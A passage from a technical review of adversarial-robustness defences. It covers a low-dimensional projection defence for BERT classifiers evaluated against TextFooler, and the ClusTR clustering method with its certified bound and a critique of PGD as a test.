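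Their defence adds two linear layers before the final classifier. The first compresses the representation h to a small number of dimensions, and the second expands it back to a full-sized vector ĥ. Training minimises

(loss on adversarial examples) + ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (dependence between ĥ and h − ĥ)

The second term makes the layers keep as much of the representation as possible. The third discourages any statistical connection between what they keep and what they discard. Accuracy and robustness were both highest with 5 to 10 dimensions.

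The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until the label changes.

| Task | Undefended | Without the projection | Without adversarial training | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 5.3% | 34.7% | 45.5% | 78.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 14.7% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Short reviews (SST-2) | 6.1% | 29.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% or 46.3% |

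Zheng and colleagues give two different figures for the full defence on SST-2. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's. The defence wasn't the best on every task. It scored 34.1% at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, while an earlier method scored 47.2%.

This doesn't refute Jetley and colleagues' finding, because the two projections are applied at different stages. Theirs removes information from the input, where a network may use many directions to recognise a class. The other is applied to BERT's final representation, after the model has already reduced the text to what the task requires. Separating two classes there takes only one direction, so discarding the rest has almost no effect on accuracy.

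The improvement on film reviews must come from how the extra terms change the rest of the model during training, because the projection itself can't stop the attacks. The two added layers and the final classifier are all linear, so together they act as one linear classifier on h. With two classes, its decision depends on a single direction in h, and a projection to five dimensions can preserve any direction.

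TextFooler and the other two attacks tested query the defended model as they search, which is a stronger test than reusing old adversarial examples. But none of the three was designed to defeat the projection. An adaptive attack would choose the synonyms that move ĥ furthest towards the wrong class.

### Making the ordinary classes tighter

The training methods described so far all use perturbed inputs. In *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) instead cluster the representations of ordinary images. Their method, ClusTR, first trains a network normally, then removes the last layer and continues training with a loss that pulls each representation towards a centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. The network labels a new image according to how close its representation is to each class's centres. The defence by Joe and colleagues,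 by contrast, gives adversarial examples a centre of their own.

Alfarra and colleagues prove that tight classes can give some robustness. If μ₁ is the nearest centre to f(x) and μ₂ is the nearest centre of another class, no perturbation can change the label if its L2 length is below

( ‖f(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖f(x) − μ₁‖² ) / ( 2K · ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ )

Here K limits how fast the representation can change. Moving the image by a distance of 1 moves the representation by at most K.

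Suppose the centres are 1 apart and the representation lies between them, 0.2 from its own centre. The guaranteed distance is 0.3/K. If training moves the representation exactly onto its centre, the guaranteed distance rises to 0.5/K. But if training also doubles K, the guaranteed distance is only 0.25/K in terms of the original K, which is less than the initial 0.3/K. ClusTR's loss controls the distances but not K.

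Tight classes alone don't make a classifier robust. In the collapsed networks that Su and colleagues studied, PGD could still move images almost exactly to another class's centre.

Alfarra and colleagues report that ClusTR, trained without adversarial examples, beats adversarially trained networks under PGD at 8/255 by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on SVHN. PGD may be a poor test of ClusTR, however. The probability that ClusTR gives a class falls with the squared distance to that class's centres, divided by 2σ², where σ² measures how spread out the classes are. If two classes have centres 1 apart and σ = 0.1, an image at its own class's centre gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², for the other class. At this size, rounding errors can remove much of the gradient that PGD uses. An adaptive attack could avoid the problem by working on the distances directly, reducing ‖f(x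 + δ) − μ₂‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − μ₁‖² until it is negative, where μ₁ is the centre of the image's own class and μ₂ is the centre of the other.
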